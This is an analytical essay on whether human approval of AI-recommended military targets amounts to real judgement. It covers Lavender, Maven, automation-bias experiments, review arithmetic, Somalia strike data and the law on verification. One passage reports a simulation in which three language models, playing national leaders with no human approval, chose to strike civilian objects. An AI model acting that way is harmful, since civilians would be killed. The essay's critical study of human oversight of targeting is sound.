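A decision aid can become something close to an autonomous weapon without any technical change if the operator approves whatever it recommends. Blanchard and Bruun warn of this de facto autonomous weapon. One way to test for it is to imagine replacing the operator with a timer that approves each name after 20 seconds, about as long as one Israeli officer said he spent on a name. If the same attacks would follow, including those based on the software's mistakes, the unit is in effect using its decision aid as an autonomous weapon. The one remaining difference is that a commander can order the operator to check more carefully.

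AI agents, programs that break a request into steps and carry them out, make it harder to say where in the process a person should give approval. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, as quoted in BABL AI's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, calls for developing such agents for use "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026) proposes a design for the Brazilian armed forces in which a coordinating agent divides each request among specialised agents. The design requires a person to approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems before it takes effect.

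This gate keeps the software from executing anything by itself, but the person reviewing the plan may still see only the end of a long process in which one agent chose the sources, another identified the building and a third compared the weapons. Holland Michel warns that when software merges steps that separate people used to take, a human may be left only to approve or reject the finished plan.

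### A hundred names at once

Suppose an officer receives a list of 100 suspected fighters and approves it with one signature. On the first argument, he has decided on 100 attacks because he has the authority to refuse.

Suppose also that each name has a 90% chance of being correct, the accuracy that the army's internal check reportedly found for Lavender, and that the errors are independent of one another. Then about ten of the names are likely to be wrong, and the chance that all 100 are right is roughly one in 38,000. The officer can be almost certain that the list contains civilians, but he does not know which people they are. He has decided that the list is good enough to act on without making a decision about any individual on it.

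In Blanchard and Bruun's terms, this is the kind of decision that people make before they launch an autonomous weapon. The officer accepts a general description of the targets, and the software supplies the particular ones. However, he could check the names in front of him, whereas someone who launches a weapon to search a road cannot inspect trucks that have not arrived yet. His signature only opens 100 investigations if other officers examine each person before a strike, but it may be the last check on who the men are if the next step is to find out where they live.

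### Targets that nobody sees

A ranking can matter a great deal even when the approver does everything right, because it can determine which targets get examined. For example, a program might rank 500 buildings when the staff have time to study only the top 40. The staff might examine each of the 40 for a day, consult other sources and reject 15. Every strike on the remaining 25 would still be a human decision in the stronger sense.

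Yet nobody looked at the other 460. One of them might have been a rocket store in an empty field. Destroying it would have served the commander's purpose as well as bombing the warehouse beside the flats. The staff could reject the warehouse, but they could not choose an alternative they had never seen. Holland Michel says that ranking a strike list has a "direct and essential bearing" on which targets a force attacks. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as pushing elements of judgement deeper into the system without replacing human decisions outright.

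The program determined which buildings the staff considered, much as a committee chair can influence a vote by choosing the agenda, but it would be an exaggeration to say that it decided on the 25 strikes. Human analysts also leave most buildings unexamined, so the problem is not new. The staff could reduce it by studying a random sample of lower-ranked buildings to see whether the ranking was missing better targets.

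### What a real decision requires

How much time an approver needs depends on the target. Twenty seconds might be enough for a tank firing in open country, but a day might be too little to establish whether a man belongs to Hamas's military wing. The ICRC asks states to preserve time for deliberation and to let users check a system's output against another source of information.

That source has to be independent, because an officer cannot find the faults in the intercepts behind a score by looking only at those intercepts. Wood worries that a recommendation influences all the thinking that comes after it, so an analyst could also record a view of the raw intelligence before seeing the score. This would give some protection against automation bias, which *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes as crediting a system with decision-making abilities that its designers never intended. But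 it would take time, and saving time is often the reason for buying the software.

Officers must be able to refuse a target in practice. *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* proposes mandatory override mechanisms and training suited to the context. An override button will not help much if an officer's superiors judge him by the number of targets he approves. Bode, drawing on earlier work, warns that a human in the loop may be "ornamental", giving a reassuring appearance of control without affecting decisions.

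Reasons are the best evidence that someone has made a judgement. The Brazilian design requires every recommendation to come with a justification that the user can trace to the data. The approver should also give reasons that someone else can check, such as "two sources saw him at the launch site on Tuesday". "He scored 93" only repeats the system's output. People can invent reasons afterwards, so an investigator would want to know when the approver wrote them down.

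Good results cannot replace these conditions. Holland Michel imagines a series of software-recommended strikes that harm no civilians. He argues that if nobody in the chain of command understood the system and everyone simply trusted its record, that record would not prove they had met their legal obligations. Civilians would still have good reason to prefer that system to careful officers who made more mistakes. People disagree on moral grounds about how much weight to give the result and how much to give human judgement, and calling the system a "decision aid" does not resolve that disagreement.

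Software may also have less influence than it appears to. Holland Michel describes operators who adjust a program's inputs until it produces the output they need, for example a lower estimate of civilian harm. They may do this in good faith, by finding a safer way to carry out the strike. But if they had already decided to attack and wanted a number only to justify it, they made the decision without the software.

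### Classifying the device or its use

The same equipment can be a decision aid in one attack and the decision-maker in another. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that there is no accepted benchmark for what counts as a fully autonomous weapon, and that most writers treat autonomy as a spectrum. Blanchard and Bruun suggest that the distinction between autonomous weapons and support systems may have to depend on how a system is used.

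The history of the Patriot supports them. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Automatic engagement made sense there, but the Patriot used similar logic at lower altitudes, where the objects on its radar were much harder to tell apart.

The main objection to classifying systems by use is that it comes too late. A government wants to know which rules apply before it buys a system, not after seeing how tired officers use it. An army could also describe every system by its most careful use. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy avoids part of this problem by covering weapons that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Read literally, "can" includes a Patriot even when its crew runs it manually.

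A state can use both approaches because they serve different purposes. Before fielding a system, it can classify the device by the least supervised use that the settings and planned staffing allow. A Patriot would then count as an autonomous weapon unless the army disabled the automatic mode. After an attack, investigators need to classify how officers used the system, because two officers working with Lavender in the same week may have relied on its output to very different degrees.

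Lavender has no automatic mode to disable, and no software setting can ensure that an officer reads a file. The staffing plan is the best advance guide to whether people will properly check the nominations from this kind of software, and a legal reviewer would want to see it too. If an army expects 1,000 nominations a day and each takes an hour to check, it needs 125 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Ten analysts would have less than five minutes for each nomination.

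## How much judgement human approval adds

An hour to review each nomination helps only if analysts use it to reject the wrong ones and keep the right ones. Neither Israel nor the United States has published how often its officers do this. Researchers have studied it indirectly, by giving people a simulated military task with advice from a machine or a colleague and counting how often they change their minds.

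### Experiments on machine advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with simulated drone strikes, one with 135 students and one with 423 American adults recruited online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs, each shown for about two-thirds of a second and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, and a robot gave its opinion. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

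The robot disagreed at random in half the rounds, whatever the right answer was. Participants did not know this, although the robot had told them it could be wrong. When it disagreed, the students reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time and the online group 67.3 per cent. The students' first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of rounds, but their answers after the robot disagreed were right only 53.8 per cent of the time. For the online group, the figures were 65.0 and 41.3 per cent. Decisions about the missile followed the same pattern. Whether the robot looked human made little difference. People still reversed 65.1 per cent of their identifications when it was a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box, which is closer to how targeting software looks.

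The participants may have been reasonable to defer. On average they were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers, and nobody told them during the task whether they or the robot had been right. A person who is right 72 per cent of the time and a robot that is right 90 per cent of the time would disagree in about four rounds out of 12 if their errors were independent, so six disagreements would not have made many people suspicious. The experiment therefore measures how people treat advice whose quality they cannot check. An officer looking at an unexplained score is in a similar position, although he may be able to examine the intelligence behind it, while the participants had only their memory.

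The result also weakens the case for having analysts record their own view before they see the software's output. Holbrook's participants did that, and they still changed their first answer in most rounds where the robot disagreed. Recording a first view would at least let an investigator see that the analyst had changed it.

People changed their answers less often in a much larger survey. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft with some of its features hidden. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and this advice was right or wrong at random. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.

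Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, so it is not comparable with Holbrook's. Some of the changes also corrected a mistake, so the figure is not a rate of automation bias.

Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how a person's background in AI affected the result. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. If knowledge causes this pattern, a short introductory course could make officers more deferential than no course at all. But the experiment did not train anyone, so other differences between the groups may explain the pattern.

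In May 2025 Horowitz and Kahn, with Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point, gave the same task to 236 cadets there. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were aged 25 or under. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it from a guide. When they had AI advice in these rounds, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 per cent. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as age and experience with AI.

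The cadets' training in decision-making and AI may explain the gap, but the experiment cannot establish this. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the comparison group got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Adjusting for these scores did not remove the gap. The two surveys were also three years apart, and people had become more familiar with AI in that time.

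Cadets changed their answer almost twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible if the description is true. But it also means that an army may get its officers to agree with a system more often by telling them it has passed its tests, even if the tests did not cover the cases they face.

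The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the rounds, which it calls algorithm aversion. That figure seems too high because it seems to include rounds in which participants had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. The number of rounds in the calculation is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

Recognising an aircraft is a question of fact, but an approver also has to weigh lives. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets spent three months in a simulated command centre working with an adviser whose tasks included validating targets. The adviser was a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians, with five options ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers, with about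 six million deaths in total, to sacrificing all the civilians, with about four million.

When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. Robot and human advisers had almost the same effect, with 20 of 41 cadets changing their answer after advice from a robot and 10 of 21 after advice from a human. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again, 16 of them returning to their original answer. Some cadets might have reconsidered without any advice, and the experiment had no control group to test this. Still, the results suggest that officers' judgements about acceptable civilian deaths may depend quite heavily on which recommendation they saw last.

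Two of these four studies used cadets, and none used serving officers who approve strikes. The tasks do not closely resemble real targeting, and Holbrook and colleagues note that theirs does not resemble military procedures for detecting threats. Participants had no intelligence files to read, no legal adviser to ask, and no superior demanding more targets. An officer with a day to study a file might do far better.

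But the experiments may also make people look more careful than they would be at work. In the drone and aircraft tasks, the machine's advice was wrong about half the time, whereas Lavender was reportedly wrong about one time in ten. Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?*, reviewed earlier research and found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. So an officer who has seen forty good nominations in a row may be less likely to notice a bad one.

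### A measure of the approver's contribution

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, proposed a way to measure how much a person contributes to a decision made with a system's help. They call this quantity responsibility, but they mean causal responsibility, the person's own share in producing the outcome, and not legal liability or blame. For a system that sorts cases into two classes, the formula is:

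Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the person's choice, such as whether to approve an attack on a building, and Y is the system's classification of that building. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of each choice. If an officer approves half of all buildings, H(X) is 1 bit, the maximum for two options. If he approves all of them or none, it is 0. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about his choice once we know how the system classified the building. It equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of X and Y together. (The paper prints H(X) instead of H(Y) there, apparently by mistake.) The ratio is therefore the share of the uncertainty about the officer's choices that remains once we know the system's output.

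Suppose a program sorts 200 buildings and flags 100 of them as military.

- One officer always agrees with the program. He approves the 100 flagged buildings and no others, so anyone who knows the flag knows his choice. H(X|Y) is 0, and so is his responsibility.
- Another officer has independent information, such as reports from his own informants, and ignores the program. He approves half of the flagged buildings and half of the others. The flag gives no clue to his choice, H(X|Y) is 1 bit, and his responsibility is 1.
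- A third officer uses both sources and overrules the program on 10 of the flagged buildings and 10 of the others. H(X|Y) is about 0.47 bits, and so his responsibility is about 0.47.

The formula is harder to apply to targeting software that shows officers only the cases it has flagged. If an officer approves all of them, H(X) is 0 and the ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If he rejects even one, the ratio is 1, because the flag is the same in every case and gives no information about which one he rejected. An investigator has to include the cases that the software did not flag to get a meaningful ratio.

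Suppose software marks 37,000 people in a population of 2.3 million, and officers reject 3,700 of those names, approve the rest, and approve nobody outside the list. Their responsibility is then about 0.07, whether the 3,700 were exactly the people the software had marked wrongly or were picked at random.

The measure therefore captures how much influence an officer has, not how well he judges. An officer who ignored the program and tossed a coin for each building would score 1. An officer who studied every building independently and reached the same conclusions as the program would score 0, even if he would have rejected a bad nomination. A score near zero is a reason to investigate how the officers worked, but it does not prove they were rubber-stamping.

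Douer and Meyer also calculated the score for someone who makes the best possible use of a system. It depends on how well the person and the system can each tell the two classes apart, how common each class is, and how serious each kind of error is. Such a person needs less evidence of their own to act when the system raises an alarm, and more when it does not. The better the system is compared with the person, the less the person adds.

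They then tested these calculations in two laboratory experiments, in which people classified items with the help of systems of varying ability. The calculated scores correlated strongly with the measured ones and with the participants' own ratings of their responsibility. The exception was people who were poor at the task, who relied too little on a system much better than they were and so influenced the result more than they should have.

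An army could raise its officers' scores by encouraging them to ignore the software, but they would make more mistakes if the software is better than they are. Giving them a good source of information that the software lacks would be more useful, because it could increase both their influence and their accuracy.

### The arithmetic of review

If a system makes N nominations, a share e of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share c of the wrong ones, then the reviewers approve N × e × (1 − c) wrong nominations.

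N is 37,000 and e is 10 per cent in the figures for Lavender that Israeli officers gave to journalists. The table shows the result for several values of c if reviewers spend 20 seconds on each name.

| Share of errors caught (c) | Errors caught | Errors approved | Total staff hours | Staff time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3,700 | 206 | None caught |
| 25% | 925 | 2,775 | 206 | 13.3 minutes |
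| 50% | 1,850 | 1,850 | 206 | 6.7 minutes |
| 75% | 2,775 | 925 | 206 | 4.4 minutes |
| 90% | 3,330 | 370 | 206 | 3.7 minutes |

These figures count the people Lavender marked, not the people attacked or killed. They leave out relatives and neighbours, who could die in a strike on someone Lavender had marked correctly.

The 20-second figure is also disputed. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2024 Washington Post investigation and concludes that early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. On that account, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If officers spent ten minutes on each name, reviewing the list would have taken about 6,200 hours. They would have approved fewer errors only if the extra time helped them catch more.

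The experiments cannot establish an army's real value of c, but they give an idea of how much c matters. Holbrook's online participants kept their own answer about a third of the time when the robot disagreed. If reviewers caught errors at that rate, they would approve about 2,500 of the 3,700 errors. If they caught errors as often as the West Point cadets resisted wrong advice, they would approve about 300.

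The value of c depends on what reviewers look for as well as how long they take. Suppose an officer checks only that each person is a man, and one in five of the wrongly marked people is a woman. Then c is 20 per cent and 2,960 errors get through, even if the officer spends an hour on each check.

Reviewers can also reject people whom the software marked correctly, so human approval makes a list more accurate only if they reject wrong nominations at a higher rate than correct ones. If they threw out one name in ten at random, they would remove 370 errors, but 10 per cent of the remaining names would still be wrong. If they caught half of the errors and wrongly rejected a tenth of the correct names, about 5.8 per cent of the remaining names would be wrong.

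Improving the software does not necessarily reduce the number of errors approved either. If engineers cut the error rate from 10 to 5 per cent, but reviewers went from catching half of the errors to catching none because they trusted the system more, they would still approve 1,850 errors. This is an extreme case, but the research on accurate automation suggests that greater trust could cancel some of the gain.

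### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Checking whether fewer civilians die once a force starts using AI would be a more direct test than counting mistakes on a list. Shabibi (2026) attempted something like this for Somalia in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, which The Intercept published in November with Airwars, a group that records civilian harm. US forces there received Maven's computer vision in December 2017, a date Shabibi takes from the journalist Katrina Manson. Manson reported that the software arrived at Baledogle air base, where US special forces were stationed.

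Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) reports that in the two years before Maven arrived, Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes, which killed at least 25 civilians. In the two years afterwards, it recorded 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths. The share of strikes in which civilians were reportedly killed or injured rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

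Most of the increase in deaths went along with the increase in strikes. Before Maven, there were about 0.39 recorded civilian deaths per strike. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a rise to about 0.52 deaths per strike. With numbers this small, one or two especially deadly strikes could produce that difference.

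Software that finds targets faster would be expected to increase strikes, but looser rules are another obvious explanation. The Intercept (2020) had earlier reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed an Obama-era rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. The White House would neither confirm nor deny the change. According to Bot Mutiny, Shabibi's article also mentions that officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes and that the military relied more on private contractors.

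The rules changed about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period combines about fifteen months under the stricter rule with nine under the looser one. Monthly figures would help separate the two causes. If strikes and deaths had already risen by the summer of 2017, Maven could not have caused that part of the increase. It would be best to compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months under the same rules. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi acknowledges in the article that this makes it almost impossible to draw significant conclusions.

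The study therefore does not show that Maven caused more civilian deaths. It also does not rule out that Maven made individual strikes safer, since even more civilians might have died under the looser rules without it. The figures are consistent with the article's more modest claim that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm.

### Two attacks with known Maven involvement

Shabibi also describes an attack in which Maven's role is known. In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. The strike killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results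 of a second review.

The software correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the fatal mistake was the separate judgement that the people in it were a threat. The detection would have counted as a success in a test of how well Maven detects vehicles. The attack also shows how software can endanger civilians without misidentifying anything, by drawing a commander's attention to people he would otherwise not have noticed.

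In the other case, a US official said publicly that machine-learning algorithms from Project Maven had helped identify the targets of a round of strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Neither case can show whether Maven makes such deaths more or less common.

### The claim that AI protects civilians

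According to Bot Mutiny, Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy defence secretary, said in 2023 that AI could improve the "quality and accuracy" of commanders' decisions (Drinkall, 2025, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*). The IDF likewise says that its tools reduce errors.

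The claim is plausible. People make terrible mistakes without AI, sometimes because they disregard a machine that is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead.

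But the example concerns one system on one day, and the general evidence in favour of Maven is mostly about speed and staffing, which the US Army measured in exercises. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published figures showing that Maven reduced civilian deaths. Manson reported that the first Maven models sometimes detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 per cent. Those models are many years old, so the figures are weak evidence of how accurate Maven is today, but they suggest that the military put the software into use before it was reliable.

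Performance also differs between models. Drinkall had three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, play the leaders of countries in 90 simulated crises, with no person to approve their choices. All three attacked civilian objects, but Llama chose an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. A result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another. Newer models may also behave quite differently, and an army would adapt a model before using it.

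An army could test the claim without publishing anything about how its software works. It could mix targets nominated by software with targets nominated by analysts, hide which were which, and have a separate team check them all against intelligence that neither source had used. This would show which source made more mistakes and how many of those mistakes the usual reviewers caught.

It would still have to count the strikes. In Somalia, the number of strikes rose so much that deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 per cent to keep total deaths at 25. A force might argue that striking more targets saves lives by ending a war sooner, but it would need separate evidence, because an error rate cannot show this.

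## What the law requires of a commander who relies on a recommendation

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I lists the precautions that "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must take, and it does not distinguish between the tools they use. Some lawyers therefore think that once someone is planning an attack, it matters little whether the software is a weapon, a decision-maker or a decision aid.

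Michael Schmitt, the general editor of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, gave the main statement of this view in *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2024). He calls Gospel and Lavender decision-support tools and sees nothing inherently unlawful in using them. He says an analyst could do the same work by hand, though more slowly, and neither tool relieves anyone of the duty to decide reasonably. He also thinks it arguable that an army with such tools could sometimes break the law by not using them, because it might miss intelligence about a target.

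Schmitt acknowledges that he has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses the two systems. He mostly accepts the IDF's description of them, including its claim that Lavender is a database and makes no predictions, though the officers quoted by +972 Magazine contradict that claim. His point about the law holds on either account. His favourable view of the tools depends on analysts examining what the tools produce. If an approver only countersigned a name, nobody verified the target, and that breaches Article 57.

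### The duty to verify

Planners and commanders must "do everything feasible to verify" that a target is a military objective and not a civilian, a civilian object or something specially protected, such as a hospital. According to *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025), this rule is probably also customary law in both civil wars and wars between states.

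"Feasible" means practicable, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf reads this to mean that the law requires a precaution if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff or fighters who escape. Few rules of war allow this kind of comparison. A state cannot, for instance, justify deliberately attacking civilians by arguing that it would be too burdensome to refrain.

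Suppose engineers could halve a program's wrong nominations by delaying its use for a week. If 20 per cent of nominations are wrong, the delay prevents 100 mistakes in every 1,000 nominations. If 1 per cent are wrong, it prevents five. The law might require the delay only in the first case. An army that has never measured the program's error rate cannot tell how many mistakes the delay would prevent, so Wolf treats measuring it as the first precaution.

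The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, quoted in Articles of War's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), gives examples of verification, including reviewing how reliable the information is, checking the location against lists of protected sites, looking again at approved targets at reasonable intervals, and confirming during the attack that the target is the intended one. A score cannot replace these steps, because it is part of the information that needs checking. The ICRC says the law calls for decisions based on all the information from available sources, and a score is only one of those sources.

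Software can carry out some of these checks, for example by comparing coordinates with a list of hospitals. Schmitt's suggestion that an army might have to use its tools is most convincing for such software. Lavender could also serve as a check if it is what the IDF describes, a database that an analyst consults about a suspect. If it instead supplies the suspects, as the officers said, an army that stopped using it would have fewer people to attack but might know just as much about each of them.

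### When doubt remains

Under Article 50(1) of the Protocol, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for buildings that normally have a civilian purpose, such as houses and schools. The attacker therefore needs evidence that a building of this kind is a military objective.

The treaty does not specify how much doubt triggers the presumption of protection, and none of the standards below sets a percentage. Some doubt remains in almost every attack, so states do not read the rule as requiring certainty. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption about people applies only when "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the information. The Pentagon used to deny that customary law contained any such presumption, but since 2023 it has instructed commanders in its manual to presume that a target is protected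 unless the available information indicates that it is a military objective. Schmitt asks whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that the target is lawful.

A score of 90 measures doubt only if about nine in ten people with that score are in fact fighters. Even then, a threshold applies the same tolerance for error to everyone, while the presumption of civilian status applies to each person individually. Suppose a man scores 93, but his file shows that he recently bought his phone from a fighter. This gives an officer who reads the file a specific reason to doubt the score. If the officer could feasibly have read the file but did not, he cannot rely on having felt no doubt.

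A ranking is weaker evidence than a score. A building that comes first on a list of 500 only looked more suspicious than the other 499, and some building would come first even if none of the 500 had any military use.

### The reasonable commander

The law judges a commander by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. A commander who checks a target properly and is deceived may kill civilians without breaking the law, but one who avoids finding out has no such protection. Whether that commander has also committed a crime depends partly on what the commander knew and intended.

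*Fighting at Machine Speed*, by Captain Megan Ezekannagha, an artillery officer in the Texas Army National Guard, argues that the law stays the same but requires more care from commanders as AI makes more and better information available to them. If a system can show a recent image of a building in seconds, a commander will find it hard to claim that looking at one was not feasible. Ezekannagha also asks whether a commander who fails to understand or use such a system is still assessing the available information in good faith.

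The US strike on the school in Minab shows how difficult it can be to say what a commander should have known. The strike killed at least 157 people, 120 of them schoolchildren, according to *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026). Woodcock and Dorsey think the public debate has focused too much on whether AI mistook the school for a military site. They cite press reports that the Pentagon's target database held outdated information about the site and that analysts had raised concerns years earlier. A former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst said in a documentary that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but that records went years without review and leaders accepted this.

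If the analyst is right, software could have led US forces to the school by accurately repeating an old record. Woodcock and Dorsey conclude that the commanders should have known of the risk. Their conclusion is convincing if the record's date was on the screen or easy to find, but less convincing if the system had merged the record into a recommendation that did not show its age and no warning had reached the approver. In that case, the main failure was that of the people who maintained the database and designed the workflow around it. Article 57 covers those who plan attacks as well as those who decide on them, but it is not obvious that maintaining a database counts as planning an attack.

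### One man through three stages

Wolf divides verification into stages. In legal qualification, people decide which categories of people or objects they may lawfully attack. In classification, they decide whether a particular person belongs to one of those categories. In identification and location, they establish that the person in a given place is the one they meant to attack.

Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage, because carelessness at one stage can undo a careful decision at another. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because it had mistaken the embassy for a different building, not because anyone had judged embassies to be lawful targets. A soldier who sees an enemy in uniform can often classify and locate him at a glance, but with Lavender and Where's Daddy?, classifying and locating a person were reportedly separate steps, and the army could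 make a mistake at either.

Suppose a man named Karim drives a fire engine in a city governed by an armed group, and the group's civil defence service pays his wages. The army may lawfully attack members of the group's armed wing and civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities. If it instead approves attacks on every "operative" and counts everyone on the group's payroll as one, Karim becomes a target. An officer who checks whether he works for the group will only confirm the mistake, so someone has to check the definition itself.

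Wolf thinks AI has little effect on this stage because, as far as anyone knows, people, not software, decide which groups are lawful targets. But training data can change that decision in practice, and would have done so if Lavender's training data did include civil defence workers. A lawyer who approved a narrow written definition might not notice that the program had learned a broader one, so the lawyer would also have to check the training examples.

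Even if the army uses the right definition, the program cannot observe whether Karim belongs to the armed wing, so it relies on proxies, features that tend to go with membership. A uniform is also a proxy, and usually a very good one in a war between regular armies. The proxies in Karim's case are much weaker. He shares a WhatsApp group with a cousin who is a fighter, he has changed his phone, and he has moved twice because of the bombing.

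Many weak proxies together can be informative. In Wolf's illustration, a person with all ten of a program's features has a 90 per cent chance of being a fighter, while someone with nine of them might have an 80 or 75 per cent chance. A test on displaced civilians could show that the program tends to mark people like Karim. The army could then raise the threshold, but it would miss more fighters. In another of Wolf's examples, requiring a complete match makes 99 per cent of nominations correct but misses half of the fighters. The army may count missing those fighters as a military disadvantage when it decides what is feasible.

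An officer reviewing Karim's name could catch the error in two ways. He could look at the data the program used and ask whether the result makes sense. He might then see that Karim moved on the days when bombs hit his street. He could also look for evidence the program had not used, such as a duty roster that places Karim at the fire station during an attack he supposedly joined. Checking only that Karim was a man would not reveal the error.

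Finally, suppose Karim is a fighter. Software tracking his phone reports that he has come home, but he has lent the phone to his brother. An analyst could study Karim's file for a day without discovering this. A drone operator watching the door might notice, especially just before the attack. If the army classifies people correctly 90 per cent of the time and locates them correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets both right only 81 per cent of the time. An error rate for Lavender alone therefore does not show how often a strike would hit the right person.

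### Weighing the expected harm

Verifying that Karim is a fighter and is at home with his family is not enough to make an attack lawful. The army must still take precautions to spare his family. Wolf observes that attacking people when they reach home, as the Israeli army reportedly did with Where's Daddy?, seems to maximise the harm to others. If some harm still seems unavoidable, the commander must judge whether the attack is proportionate.

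Software can help with the factual part of this decision by estimating, for example, how far a blast will reach and how much difference a smaller weapon would make. Analysts can later compare these estimates with what happened to improve them. Schmitt writes that Gospel and Lavender do not produce such estimates, so if target files contained them, as +972 Magazine's sources said, they came from somewhere else.

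Taylor Woodcock, who studies international law at the Asser Institute, argues that software should not advise commanders on whether an attack's harm to civilians would be excessive. A machine-learning system compares a case with patterns in its training data, but a commander has to judge each attack in its own circumstances. The system also cannot calculate the answer, because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. Woodcock adds that the decision involves valuing human life, which software cannot do.

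The first of these arguments is partly about current technology, and a better system might take more of the circumstances into account. The lack of a common unit is harder to overcome. Suppose engineers trained a program on 10,000 attacks that commanders had approved or rejected. It might predict accurately what commanders would accept, but if they had regularly accepted too many civilian deaths, its recommendations would too. To correct this, somebody would have to decide which of the earlier judgements were wrong, using a view of what was excessive that did not come from the program.

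Some lawyers have suggested programming cautious limits into autonomous weapons, and a limit could also be useful in a support system. For example, software might block any attack estimated to kill more than three civilians until a senior officer had considered it. Officers would still be making the judgement, provided that they also assessed the attacks below the limit. The US military once used similar cut-offs to determine when an officer needed a superior's approval.

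A fixed limit on civilian deaths is dangerous because people may treat any attack below it as lawful. Bo and Dorsey (2024), in *The 'Need' for Speed*, cite the claim by +972 Magazine's sources that the Israeli army accepted up to 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking Hamas target. The IDF denies working this way. A fixed limit ignores differences between targets and circumstances. Twenty deaths might be excessive if the target is a guard but not if he is a commander about to launch a major attack, and the judgment could change for the same guard from one day to the next.

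Ezekannagha, who favours using AI to direct artillery, also sees the greatest legal risk in a recommendation that makes the proportionality decision look already settled. She would require operators to be able to edit the commands the system generates. If they cannot change or override these commands, she argues, the system is in effect making the decision, even when a person formally authorises it.

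### Speed and volume

An officer who receives 96 files in an eight-hour shift has five minutes for each. He may use the time well, miss an error in the file and approve a target that any reasonable officer would have approved after five minutes. A lawyer who looks only at that approval may find no fault with it, but the army decided how many files to send the officer, and with more time he might have found the error.

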